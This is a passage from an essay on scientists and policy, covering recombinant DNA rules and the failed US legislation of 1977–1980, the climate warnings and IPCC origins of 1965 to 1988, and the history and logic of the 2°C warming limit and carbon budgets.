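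It is reasonable to attribute the start of the breach to confusion, as both Cook-Deegan and the district court did. Rivalry between universities would explain the haste. The commercial talks are more relevant to what came afterwards, when the group had a reason to keep the results and stay quiet about them. Nobody was put at risk, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than the vectors the rules allowed. But the NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently learned of the breach from a journalist, six months late.

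The strict containment rules for DNA from human and other primate cells helped Genentech beat two universities to human insulin. Genentech made its DNA from chemicals, and the rules did not cover synthetic genes because they contain only what the chemist puts there. Human insulin consists of two chains with 21 and 30 amino acids, and three DNA letters specify each amino acid, so the chemists needed little more than 150 letters of code. They made a gene for each chain, grew the chains in separate bacteria and joined them afterwards. Genentech announced its success on 6 September 1978. That month, Gilbert's group, which was working from natural DNA, had to take its human insulin experiment to a P4 facility at a military laboratory in England, and came back with the rat gene because of contamination.

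### How the rules applied to companies

The NIH could punish its own grantees. It held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist, for five months over a missing document, although the investigators concluded that his laboratory had kept to the safety rules. Companies without federal money had no grants to lose, and *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government document, stated that no statute allowed the government to make them comply. Instead, the government offered faster handling of patent applications to anyone who certified that they were following the NIH guidelines in whole or in part.

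All the companies that *Chemical & Engineering News* contacted in 1977 said they complied, according to a clipping filed with Fornell's (1977) *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*. Irving Johnson, a research executive at Lilly, recalled in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that Lilly had also stopped work until after Asilomar. No inspector checked the companies' accounts, but they are believable, because a drug company needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it could sell anything, and an accident would have ruined a small firm like Genentech.

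Two of the NIH's rules caused companies trouble. The ten-litre limit on cultures allowed plenty for an experiment but far too little for making a drug. Companies also feared that telling the NIH committee about their methods would reveal them to competitors. The American Scientific Affiliation reports that the NIH relaxed the rules for industrial research partly in response to these complaints. By 1980 the committee was reviewing plans for large-scale production that Genentech and Lilly had submitted voluntarily, and its members had to decide whether to discuss trade secrets in closed meetings. LeRoy Walters, a long-serving member, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the NIH director encouraged these reviews as a stopgap until other agencies were ready to take over.

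### Why Congress passed no law

In May 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, counts twelve bills on the subject in that Congress. Scientists most feared Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have set up an independent commission of eleven people, six of them non-biologists, to write standards and license laboratories. It also provided for inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

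Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University and a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, brought together more than two dozen scientific groups to oppose the bill. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (August 1977), reports their complaints that the commission would be an expensive new bureaucracy, that laypeople would have too much authority, and that four years of experiments had turned up no harm. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that some of those who first raised the alarm were now trying to head off the strictest provisions. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill around the last week of September, which The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited to the scientists' campaign. The same article claimed that junior faculty risked their careers if they objected to their tenured colleagues' research.

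The lobbyists wanted different things. Many researchers had asked Congress that spring for a uniform national law because they feared every town would follow Cambridge and write its own. Halvorson could accept most of a milder House bill that left authority with the health department. Harvard wanted federal rules to override local ones, and withdrew its support from a 1978 House bill when an amendment weakened that provision. The chairman of the House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes. Two bills passed committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

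Lobbying was only one reason the bills failed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted penalties and others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Cook-Deegan also cites the growing agreement that accidents were unlikely and the news that UCSF had cloned the insulin gene, which drew attention to the benefits of the research. He thinks the result might have been different if the UCSF breach had become public in the spring, while the bills still had momentum. By the time *Science* published the story, Kennedy was giving up. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson, who had questioned Rutter about the breach, introduced a much weaker bill that would only have required companies and other institutions not covered by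 the existing rules to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on that bill either.

### Whether commerce loosened the rules

Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* that biomedical researchers behaved like any other industry facing regulation, and that governments eased the rules partly because they did not want to fall behind other countries. Sheldon Krimsky and Martin Kenney, who studied the ties between universities and biotechnology companies, also thought commercial interests had compromised scientists' independence. Wright also doubts that the reassuring evidence was as strong as the people citing it claimed. The experts at Falmouth in 1977 focused on whether *E. coli* K-12 could start an epidemic, which left open some questions about the risks to laboratory workers and about other host organisms.

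Others hold that the NIH relaxed the rules because the danger had turned out to be small. Fredrickson admitted that the original drafters had lacked advice from infection experts, who would have told them how unlikely the K-12 strain was to cause an epidemic. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) shows that the rules changed in steps, and that the changes centred on K-12. About 80% of studies used that strain, and scientists knew more about it than any other. Maxine Singer, a government scientist with no company, was complaining by early 1979 that the loosening was too slow. According to Walters, other industrialised countries relaxed their policies at about the same time. Wright's argument about international competition would also predict this, so it does little to decide between the two explanations.

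The order of events is more informative. Berg publicly expressed doubts about the controversy in 1977, three years before DNAX was founded. Gilbert campaigned against legislation that year and helped to found Biogen the next. Both men changed their minds before their companies existed, although a scientist may expect to profit before founding a company. Cohen's case is harder to judge because he was already advising Cetus and had a patent application pending when he produced evidence in 1977 that bacteria can join foreign DNA inside their own cells. Opponents of the Kennedy bill used this evidence to argue that the technique created nothing new. But other laboratories could repeat the experiment, and its validity didn't depend on his financial interests.

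It would also be useful to compare the votes of scientists with and without holdings, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the NIH committee. The February 1982 vote might be the best place to start. In 1981, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell had proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties, and Walters says that some of the organisers of Asilomar also wanted this. The committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. This looks like evidence against commercial influence, but it is weak because the rules were already voluntary for companies, so the vote put no new burden on them.

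Commercial influence is more likely to show in the rules that mattered mainly to companies, such as the ten-litre limit, and the NIH did respond to companies' complaints about those. The evidence about K-12 is probably enough to explain why the rules for ordinary laboratory work were loosened, and academics who wanted to get on with their experiments had pressed for this whether or not they had shares. The drug companies do not seem to have caused the failure of legislation either. *Chemical & Engineering News* found in 1977 that they expected to cope with federal laws better than other laboratories would. No experiment in these years revealed a serious danger, so nobody found out whether scientists with shares in the industry would have agreed to stricter rules.

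## Climate scientists who warned before warming was detectable, 1965 to 1988

The molecular biologists could stop the experiments that worried them because they ran those experiments themselves. Climate scientists were warning about coal, oil and gas that everybody else burned, and for most of this period they could not show that carbon dioxide had already warmed the climate. They got governments to fund research and to set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, but by the end of that year no treaty limited carbon dioxide emissions. They also got governments to sign a climate convention in 1992.

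### The 1965 report

In July 1965 Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, told the White House in a memo that his committee was studying the greenhouse effect as part of a larger report on pollution. DeSmog (2024), a news site that investigates the fossil fuel industry, described the memo. Members of the same committee had argued about missile defence. Five scientists led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote the report's 22-page appendix on carbon dioxide, which came out that November.

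The panel had strong evidence that carbon dioxide was building up in the air. One of its five members, Charles Keeling, had organised measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole since 1958. About 15,000 readings showed that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36% in five years. This increase was half of the amount people had released by burning fossil fuels. The panel expected an increase of about 25% by 2000.

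The panel was much less sure about temperature. Using a calculation by the meteorologist Fritz Möller, it estimated that 25% more carbon dioxide could warm the surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, depending on how water vapour responded, but it thought these figures were probably too high. Weather records showed that the world had warmed by about 0.5°C between 1885 and 1940, when people had added little carbon dioxide, and had then cooled slightly by 1960, while they were adding a great deal. The panel concluded that climatic "noise" had at least partly hidden any effect of carbon dioxide.

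The panel recommended more measurements, better computer models, and research into deliberately cooling the Earth, for example by spreading small reflecting particles over the tropical oceans. It did not mention burning less fuel in its conclusions. The panel estimated that making the Earth 1% more reflective might cost $500 million a year, which its members did not consider excessive.

### How to predict a warming that nobody can measure

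Climate scientists could predict warming before it was detectable because they knew that carbon dioxide was increasing and what it does to radiation. They did not need to extrapolate from a temperature record. Similarly, somebody in London can safely predict in March that July will be warmer, even if the past fortnight has been getting colder, because they know the sun will be higher in the sky.

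Sunlight passes through carbon dioxide almost freely, but the gas absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the warm ground gives off. The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much energy to space as it absorbs from the sun, about 240 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide reduces the outgoing flow by about 4 watts per square metre, or 1.7%, and the planet then warms until the flow recovers. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the temperature has to rise by only about a quarter of 1.7%. The Earth radiates like a body at 255 degrees above absolute zero, so it warms by about 1.1°C.

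The rest depends on feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds could either amplify or reduce the warming. Suppose each degree of warming causes a further fraction *f* of a degree, which in turn causes more. An initial warming of 1°C then grows to 1/(1 − *f*) degrees. The total is 1.5°C if *f* is one third, 3°C if it is two thirds, and 4.5°C if it is seven ninths. Small errors about clouds can therefore change the total a lot, especially when *f* is already large.

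In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists, led by the MIT meteorologist Jule Charney, to judge how reliable computer models of the climate were. The models predicted 2°C to 3.5°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. Charney's panel looked for a process that might cancel the warming and found none. It estimated about 3°C but widened the range to 1.5°C to 4.5°C, mainly because the effect of clouds was uncertain. It added that the oceans would delay the warming by decades. In the report's foreword, Verner Suomi warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

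Two years later, James Hansen and six colleagues at NASA calculated that warming from carbon dioxide should rise above natural variation by the end of the century, and that the 1980s would very probably be warmer. A cool 1980s and 1990s would have been strong evidence against these predictions. The team also projected about 2.5°C of warming in the twenty-first century if energy use grew slowly and fossil fuels supplied only part of the growth.

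### Two American reports in 1983

Two official American reports came out within days of each other in October 1983. In one, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected 2°C of warming by about 2040 and thought even a worldwide ban on coal by 2000 would delay this by only fifteen years. In the other, a National Research Council committee led by the physicist William Nierenberg found reason for concern but advised more research before any action against fossil fuels. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, contrasts the council's "wait and see" approach with the potentially catastrophic consequences the EPA described.

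The two groups disagreed less than their tone suggests. The EPA's staff thought the warming was nearly unavoidable, so they recommended preparing for it and speeding up research. Neither group asked for immediate cuts in fossil fuels.

Thomas Schelling, who had helped found arms control theory, served on Nierenberg's committee. He thought there was a negligible chance that the Soviet Union, China and the United States, which held most of the known coal, would agree to fair and lasting limits on its use. The study's sponsors had chosen much of its framing before the experts met. Congress had ordered the study in a law about carbon-rich fuels, and the Department of Energy managed the research, so people called the subject "the carbon dioxide problem". Schelling gave this as the reason the committee concentrated on carbon dioxide when other gases mattered too.

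### What changed at Villach in 1985

In October 1985, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Council of Scientific Unions hosted a meeting of 89 scientists from 29 countries in Villach, Austria. Many histories credit this meeting with the scientific consensus that put climate change on the political agenda. To check this, Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the meeting's conclusions with those of earlier assessments.

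| Assessment | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | None, as the panel dealt only with science |
| First Villach conference, 1980 | 1.5–4.5°C | More research; too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide |
| EPA, 1983 | 1.5–4.5°C | Prepare to adapt; speed up research |
| National Research Council, 1983 | 1.5–4.5°C | More research before limiting fossil fuels |
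| Villach conference, 1985 | 1.5–4.5°C | Use the findings in policy; consider a treaty if necessary |

The scientific estimate of warming had not changed in six years and, if anything, had become less certain. The background study for the 1985 meeting gave a range of 1.5°C to 5.5°C and expected carbon dioxide to double somewhat later than earlier studies had. The participants nevertheless stated that government policies on energy and emissions could profoundly affect future warming, and that planners should stop assuming the past climate was a reliable guide.

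Several participants gave a scientific reason for the new urgency. A 1985 paper by Veerabhadran Ramanathan and colleagues had shown that methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators might together matter as much as carbon dioxide. If the other gases add half as much warming as carbon dioxide does, the total equals the effect of doubled carbon dioxide when carbon dioxide alone has supplied two thirds of it. Because each doubling has the same effect, carbon dioxide then has to rise only by a factor of 2 to the power of two thirds, or 1.59, from a pre-industrial level of about 275 parts per million to roughly 437. A 1983 conference had projected 440 by 2025. The danger was therefore expected within the working lives of people then at school, rather than late in the next century.

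Franz replies that specialists already knew about the role of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Papers on these gases dated back to 1975, and the National Research Council had discussed them in 1983 while still advising caution. Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who helped lead the council's work, had told Congress in 1984 that the situation called for "caution not panic". At Villach he announced that he had changed his mind and that it was time to start on a convention. He called the role of the other gases a surprise, although his colleagues had already written about it. After 1985 the policy debate immediately returned to carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, and no lobby of cattle ranchers or rice farmers appeared.

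Franz finds better explanations in who attended and who invited them. The participants came as individuals and were told to set aside their national points of view. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just seen governments sign a convention on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. Many participants were engineers, biologists and government scientists who had not followed the subject closely, and they asked practical questions. An Alberta official had asked James Bruce, the Canadian chairman, whether the province was wasting money by bailing out farms hit by drought.

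This evidence is persuasive about the science but weaker against the argument about dates, since a finding can be old to specialists and still change what a wider group thinks it should do. That change also affects when an epistemic community can be said to have existed, because Haas's definition requires a common policy aim. By 1979 the climate scientists shared causal beliefs and standards of evidence, but many of them wanted only more research. A common policy aim beyond that is hard to find before 1985.

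The Villach conclusions spread in a way that fits Haas's account. Gordon Goodman, who had attended the Villach meeting, advised the World Commission on Environment and Development, a UN body led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Several observers told Franz that Goodman drafted the climate passages of the commission's widely read 1987 report, which paraphrase and cite the Villach text.

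### The advisory group and the panel that replaced it

In July 1986 the three sponsors of the Villach conference set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG). It had six members, two from each sponsor, including the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe and Goodman. Bolin later said the group had "no money and no muscle". Goodman raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy, where participants proposed limits on the rate of warming.

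The members were distinguished, but they had no formal duty to report to governments, or even to their sponsors' governing bodies. An observer compared them to private consultants. Pearce and Mahony (2023) also describe the group as small, underfunded and arguably too far from the policy process to be effective. It last met in 1990.

American officials were already working on a replacement. Tolba had written to Secretary of State George Shultz to urge action, and the federal agencies could not agree on how to respond. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not written it. Agrawala suspects a further motive, since the department had its own assessment under way and had tried with little success to promote it at Villach. The White House did not want expensive measures. The EPA and the State Department favoured a convention but wanted governments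 to help settle the science first. The two sides compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change, which gave opponents more time and supporters a better chance of a later treaty.

The WMO's governing bodies adopted the idea in mid-1987, months before that year's workshops and a year before the Toronto conference of June 1988. This timing rules out the popular explanation that the workshops led to the conference, which in turn gave impetus to the IPCC. Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who helped organise the workshops, held this view. The IPCC held its first session in November 1988, with Bolin as chairman.

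The experts had created the demand for an assessment, but the American government largely decided its form. In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin suggests that the United States probably wanted more control over any decision about cutting emissions. The United States chaired the working group on responses and reportedly used that position to argue that nothing further was urgent. Skodvin adds that this group may have protected the scientists by giving governments somewhere else to argue about policy.

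### Legitimacy and policy detail

Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but every government present must approve each sentence of the short summaries for policymakers. Agrawala, who had worked for the panel, compares the approval sessions to a foxtrot by a drunken couple. At the 1990 meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, a British diplomat watched delegates gather at the front of the hall and shout at each other. The meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late.

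In return, the panel gained an audience that the AGGG never had. Fourteen countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended the first session, and 98 attended the 1995 session that accepted the second assessment. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations until 1993, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many officials and made them more ready to negotiate. He thought governments would "definitely not" have signed the 1992 convention without the IPCC. Ripert had also chaired an IPCC committee, so he was not neutral, but he had seen both processes from the inside.

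The IPCC provided less policy detail than the Bellagio participants had. They had told governments how fast the climate could safely change and how deeply they would have to cut emissions to stay within that rate, while the IPCC avoids recommending policies. Agrawala concludes that the IPCC's reports had mostly triggered and sustained concern, and had done much less to shape what governments did. The reports could also arrive late. In 1994 Ripert's successor, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, complained that the panel had helped to create a convention and then could not supply it with advice when asked.

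Agrawala still considers the IPCC's cautious statements easier to defend than Bellagio's limits, which depended on a judgement about how much change society should tolerate. The IPCC had the same difficulty when it went beyond natural science. In 1995 governments at first refused to approve a report from its economists, who had valued a life in rich countries at $1.5 million and one in developing countries at $150,000.

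Governments probably would not have agreed to a convention straight after Villach in any case. Agrawala thinks that the science of climate change in 1985 was at least as strong as the science of ozone when governments signed the ozone convention that year. But no group of influential governments wanted a climate treaty, because serious action would have meant rebuilding the energy supply of most economies, and more specific advice from the AGGG would not have changed their minds.

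### Hansen's statistic

On 23 June 1988, during a severe American drought, Hansen told a Senate committee that the warming was already visible. The world was now about 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1951 to 1980. During those thirty years, the annual global temperature had typically differed from that average by about 0.13°C (one standard deviation).

The warming of 0.4°C was 3.1 times the standard deviation of yearly temperatures, 0.13°C. If yearly temperatures vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a year that warm would occur by chance about once in a thousand years. Hansen more cautiously put the probability at about 1%, so he told the senators with 99% confidence that the warming was real. He also said, with "a high degree of confidence", that the greenhouse effect was the cause. News reports often conflated the two claims.

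Many colleagues who expected greenhouse warming objected to the argument. A year later the journal *Science* titled its account of the dispute "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". One difficulty is that yearly temperatures are not independent, because the oceans store heat and can release it over decades. We can learn little from thirty years of data about swings that last longer than that. Suppose slow natural drifts have a standard deviation of 0.15°C, in addition to the yearly 0.13°C. The combined standard deviation is then about 0.20°C (the square root of 0.13² + 0.15²). The same warming is now only two standard deviations, and the chance of it occurring naturally rises from one in a thousand to about one in forty-five.

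The earlier record suggested such drifts were possible, since the world had warmed by 0.5°C before 1940, when there was much less carbon dioxide to explain it. Even a perfect test of this kind could only show that something unusual had happened. Attributing the warming to carbon dioxide required separate evidence, because a brighter sun or a lack of volcanic eruptions might also warm the planet.

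In 1990 the IPCC agreed with the objectors. It found that the warming of the past century was consistent with the models but no larger than natural variability could produce, and it thought unequivocal detection unlikely for a decade or more. Five years later it concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence on the climate. David Warrilow, who advised the British government on climate science from 1988 to 2016, describes both findings in a review of the science and the negotiations (Warrilow 2017).

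Both assessments gave the same figure for the observed warming, 0.3°C to 0.6°C since the late nineteenth century, so temperature measurements had not settled the matter. The method had improved. Researchers now looked for a "fingerprint", a pattern of change across regions and heights in the atmosphere that carbon dioxide and other pollution would produce and natural causes would not. Hansen had reached the right conclusion seven years early, but the calculation he gave the Senate was not enough to establish it.

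### How early the signal could have been seen

The clearest fingerprint of extra carbon dioxide is that the lower atmosphere warms while the stratosphere above it cools. A brighter sun would tend to warm both. In 1965, Revelle's panel expected 25% more carbon dioxide to cool the air at a height of 40 kilometres by about 4°C, and was more confident of changes there than at the surface. Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the full pattern of warming and cooling in 1967.

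Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, asked when scientists could have detected human-caused climate change if they had had today's instruments in 1860. They ran a standard fingerprint test on simulations from nine climate models and found that cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere would have been identifiable by about 1885, or by 1894 with good measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone.

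Carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899. That would have been enough to detect the human signal in the stratosphere, where little natural variation resembles it. Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* explains that natural and human patterns look more alike in the lower atmosphere, where warming became detectable only after 1950. The result assumes that the models simulate natural variation about correctly, which the researchers checked against observations.

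So the scientists of 1965 to 1988 were looking for the signal mainly where it was hardest to see. They had little choice, since global satellite measurements of the atmosphere began only in the late 1970s. Santer's team thinks earlier knowledge could conceivably have led to earlier action but leaves the question to historians. More recent politics gives some reason to doubt that it would have. The US Department of Energy disputed the stratospheric fingerprint in a 2025 report, and Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) had to correct the report in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*.

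### Uncertainty as the problem to solve

From 1965 most official reports treated climate change as a question that research would answer. In 1977 the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, part of a study of energy and climate, warned that reliable estimates of the changes could well take decades. It listed possible responses as another question for research. The US Department of Energy soon had an office to run a national programme of carbon dioxide research. The 1979 World Climate Conference urged governments to "foresee and prevent" harmful changes, but it started an international research programme. The 1992 climate convention commits its members to research that will "reduce or eliminate the remaining uncertainties".

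This framing had advantages. Officials who disagreed about energy could agree to pay for the satellites and computers that the fingerprint studies needed. At the 1988 Toronto conference, Britain's policy was to do more research and take only "no-regrets" measures, which would be worthwhile anyway. In 1990 it opened the Hadley Centre, which became one of the main centres for climate modelling.

It also suggested that governments should decide after the uncertainty had shrunk, but the main uncertainty hardly shrank for decades. The IPCC still gave Charney's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 2014, though its 2007 report had used a slightly higher lower limit. The panel did not narrow the range substantially until 2021, when it gave 2.5°C to 4°C, so a government waiting since 1979 for a better estimate would have waited 42 years. In 1987, the Bellagio participants warned that most responses would come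 too late if policymakers waited for the uncertainty to become acceptably small.

Uncertainty is not by itself a reason to wait. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the warming, so that 3°C does 9 units of harm. If the warming is equally likely to be 1.5°C or 4.5°C, the average is still 3°C, but the expected harm is the average of 2.25 and 20.25, or 11.25 units, which is 25% more than if 3°C were certain. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who testified in 1988, compared action to insurance and told the senators that whether to buy it was a value judgement that could not be settled by science.

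Opponents of emissions limits did not need to prove the scientists wrong, because everyone had already agreed that doubt was a reason for more study. Agrawala reports that American industry groups sent the IPCC identical review comments through several channels, which made a minority view look more common than it was. Warrilow also describes industrial and political interests encouraging doubt to slow any response.

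It is less clear that a different framing would have produced cuts. Governments signed the ozone convention on evidence that was probably no better, but replacing a few chemicals costs much less than replacing coal and oil. Cost probably explains most of the delay, and the promise of better science made the delay easier to defend.

The framing also left out who had caused the problem and who should pay. Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC partly because it had few members from developing countries, and they thought climate change could not be separated from economic development. In 1990 they pressed for the treaty talks to move to the UN General Assembly, where poor countries had more votes, and the United States eventually agreed.

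## The two-degree limit as a number set by experts

The 1992 climate convention commits its members to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define "dangerous". Governments later agreed on a limit of 2°C above the pre-industrial level. An economist had suggested that number in passing in 1975, and the arguments for it have changed several times since.

### Where the number came from

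William Nordhaus of Yale University needed a limit on carbon dioxide so that he could estimate the cost of meeting it. In papers of 1975 and 1977, he suggested keeping the climate within its normal long-term range. Past climates had differed by about 5°C, he wrote, and the present one was near the warm end, so another 2°C or 3°C would take the world outside anything in the past several hundred thousand years. He gave no data or references for this. Oppenheimer and Petsonk, in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, quote him calling the proposed standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and doubting that he had even judged the direction of the desired change correctly. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, report that Nordhaus had by then forgotten making the suggestion.

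The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), the small body that the IPCC displaced, first proposed a limit on the speed of warming, 0.1°C per decade, based on how forests and coastlines would respond. After looking at coral reefs and other impacts, its experts added limits on total warming. Their 1990 report gave two of these limits, 1°C, above which ecosystems might suffer rapid and unpredictable damage, and 2°C, above which the risk of grave damage would rise quickly. As Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) points out, the report did not suggest that 2°C was safe. Politicians nevertheless took up the higher figure, and no climate treaty contains a number for the speed of warming.

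In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government, calculated a limit of 2°C. It took the range of global average temperatures over roughly the past 800,000 years, from about 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the last warm period. It then allowed a margin of 0.5°C at each end, which put the tolerable maximum at 16.6°C. The average at the time was 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming. Adding the 0.7°C of warming since pre-industrial times gave the 2°C limit.

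The result depends heavily on the margin, which was a judgement. With no margin, the same calculation gives 1.5°C, and with a margin of 1°C it gives 2.5°C. The premise is also odd, because a temperature the Earth has had before may not suit the people who live on it now, and the council's tolerable range extends down to an ice age.

### From the German council to Paris

The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber told Jaeger and Jaeger that the council's reasoning was his. They credit him with convincing Angela Merkel, who was then Germany's environment minister and chaired the first conference of the convention's members in Berlin in 1995. The next year the EU's environment ministers, including Merkel, declared that global temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

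The order of events is consistent with expert influence, and Merkel connects the two bodies. But Carlo Jaeger worked at the Potsdam institute that Schellnhuber directed, and the article thanks Schellnhuber for comments. Oppenheimer and Petsonk emphasise another path, through the Dutch government, which used the AGGG's work in 1989 to press for keeping climate change within "tolerable limits". Oppenheimer had helped to organise the AGGG's workshops. In *2°C*, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) find no clear origin for the target and note that neither scientists nor politicians claim it as their own.

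American diplomats reportedly removed the 2°C limit from a draft statement for the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of large industrial economies. In 2009 the G8 endorsed the limit, and so did the Copenhagen Accord, which recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The IPCC had never recommended this limit. According to Cointe and colleagues, the panel cited it as a proposal by the European Union. In 2010, at Cancún, 2°C became the formal goal of the UN climate convention. The Paris Agreement of 2015 changed the goal to "well below" 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C.

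The experts probably influenced the form of the goal more than whether there was one. In 1987 the US Congress had already made it policy to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations, and the 1992 convention also expresses its objective in concentrations. Nordhaus had treated 2°C as roughly equivalent to doubling carbon dioxide. Once scientists expected about 3°C from a doubling, the same 2°C limit became much stricter, allowing only about 1.6 times the pre-industrial concentration.

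### Three readings of two degrees

Jaeger and Jaeger say the limit can be understood as the edge of a catastrophe, as the best balance of costs and benefits, or as a focal point, which is an option that parties choose because each expects the others to choose it. They compare several arguments that might have justified 2°C, and these point to very different limits.

| Argument | Limit it suggests |
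|---|---|
| Avoid a breakdown of the Atlantic circulation | About 2.5°C |
| Avoid large sea-level rise over millennia | Well below 2°C |
| Nordhaus's cost-benefit analysis of 2008 | About 3.5°C |
| Cost and damage figures that the European Commission quoted in 2005 | 0.5°C to 1°C |
| Cost and damage curves fitted to the Stern Review | About 2°C |

Thresholds for catastrophic climate change may exist at many temperatures, but the arguments from Atlantic circulation and sea level do not single out 2°C. Experts put the chance that the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north, would break down this century anywhere between 0 and 80%, and computer simulations suggested that keeping warming below 2.5°C would avoid a breakdown. The assessment that Jaeger and Jaeger use projected only modest losses to European fishing and coasts, and possible gains for farming in some parts of Europe.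 It offers little reassurance, however, because it did not analyse the effects on weather in the southern hemisphere. Concern about sea level supports a stricter limit. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2008 that even the carbon dioxide already in the air was too much.

A cost-benefit analyst would tighten the limit half a degree at a time and stop when the next half degree cost more than the damage it prevented. The European Commission tried to defend 2°C this way, quoting estimates that 2.5°C of warming would cost 1.5% to 2% of world output and that cutting emissions would slow growth by about 0.003% a year. Jaeger and Jaeger calculated that tightening the limit from 2.5°C to 2°C would save about 0.5% of output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%, so the Commission's own figures implied a much lower limit. Nordhaus got 3.5°C largely because he made different assumptions about damage, costs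 and how much to discount the future. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government can be used to derive 2°C only by adding the curves that Stern left out.

The focal point reading comes from Thomas Schelling, the arms control theorist. Suppose a dozen strangers will each win a million dollars if they all meet in Paris at noon on Sunday, but they cannot talk beforehand. Many would go to the Eiffel Tower, because each would expect the others to think of it. The two-degree limit stood out in a similar way because 2 is a round number, most people find a temperature easier to picture than a concentration of gas, and the EU had repeated the limit for over a decade. Jaeger and Jaeger prefer this reading, and it fits the history best, because it explains how agreement could grow while the justification kept changing.

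The idea of a focal point explains less about emissions. The strangers in Paris all want to be in the same place, whereas each government would prefer the others to make the expensive cuts. A focal point can help governments agree on a benchmark, but it gives them little reason to act. Jaeger and Jaeger accept that no major economy will cut emissions if it expects serious disruption. They hope that some countries will show that cutting emissions can pay, and that others will follow.

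### From a temperature to tonnes of carbon

Governments cannot regulate the world's temperature, so somebody had to translate the limit into emissions. By 2009 scientists had found that warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Each temperature limit therefore corresponds to a fixed total, called a carbon budget. The German council published a "budget approach" that year and calculated that industrialised countries would need to cut emissions by about 80% by 2030 to keep warming below 2°C.

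A large group of climate scientists updates the IPCC's main figures every year. Their latest estimate, in IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026. At the 2025 rate of about 43 billion tonnes a year, that would last three years. Health Policy Watch's *Planet on course to permanently breach 1.5C* explains that this budget gives only an even chance of staying within the limit, and that the budgets for 1.6°C and 1.7°C would last roughly eight and twelve years. Each extra tenth of a degree allows very roughly another 200 billion tonnes.

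The budget also implies that warming continues until net carbon dioxide emissions reach about zero. At the Paris conference, governments asked the IPCC to study warming of 1.5°C, and its 2018 report found that limiting warming to that level would require net zero around 2050. Britain wrote that date into law the following year. Such a specific date is good evidence that the experts' calculation shaped the law.

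Governments have never agreed on how to divide the budget. Under the Paris Agreement, each chooses its own target, and UNEP compares the total with what the limit requires. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that, in the latest comparison, global emissions would need to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to overshoot 1.5°C as little as possible, but would fall by 11% to 15% if governments fully carried out their pledges. The shortfall in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for that path and 6 billion for staying below 2°C, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

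### Objections to a temperature limit

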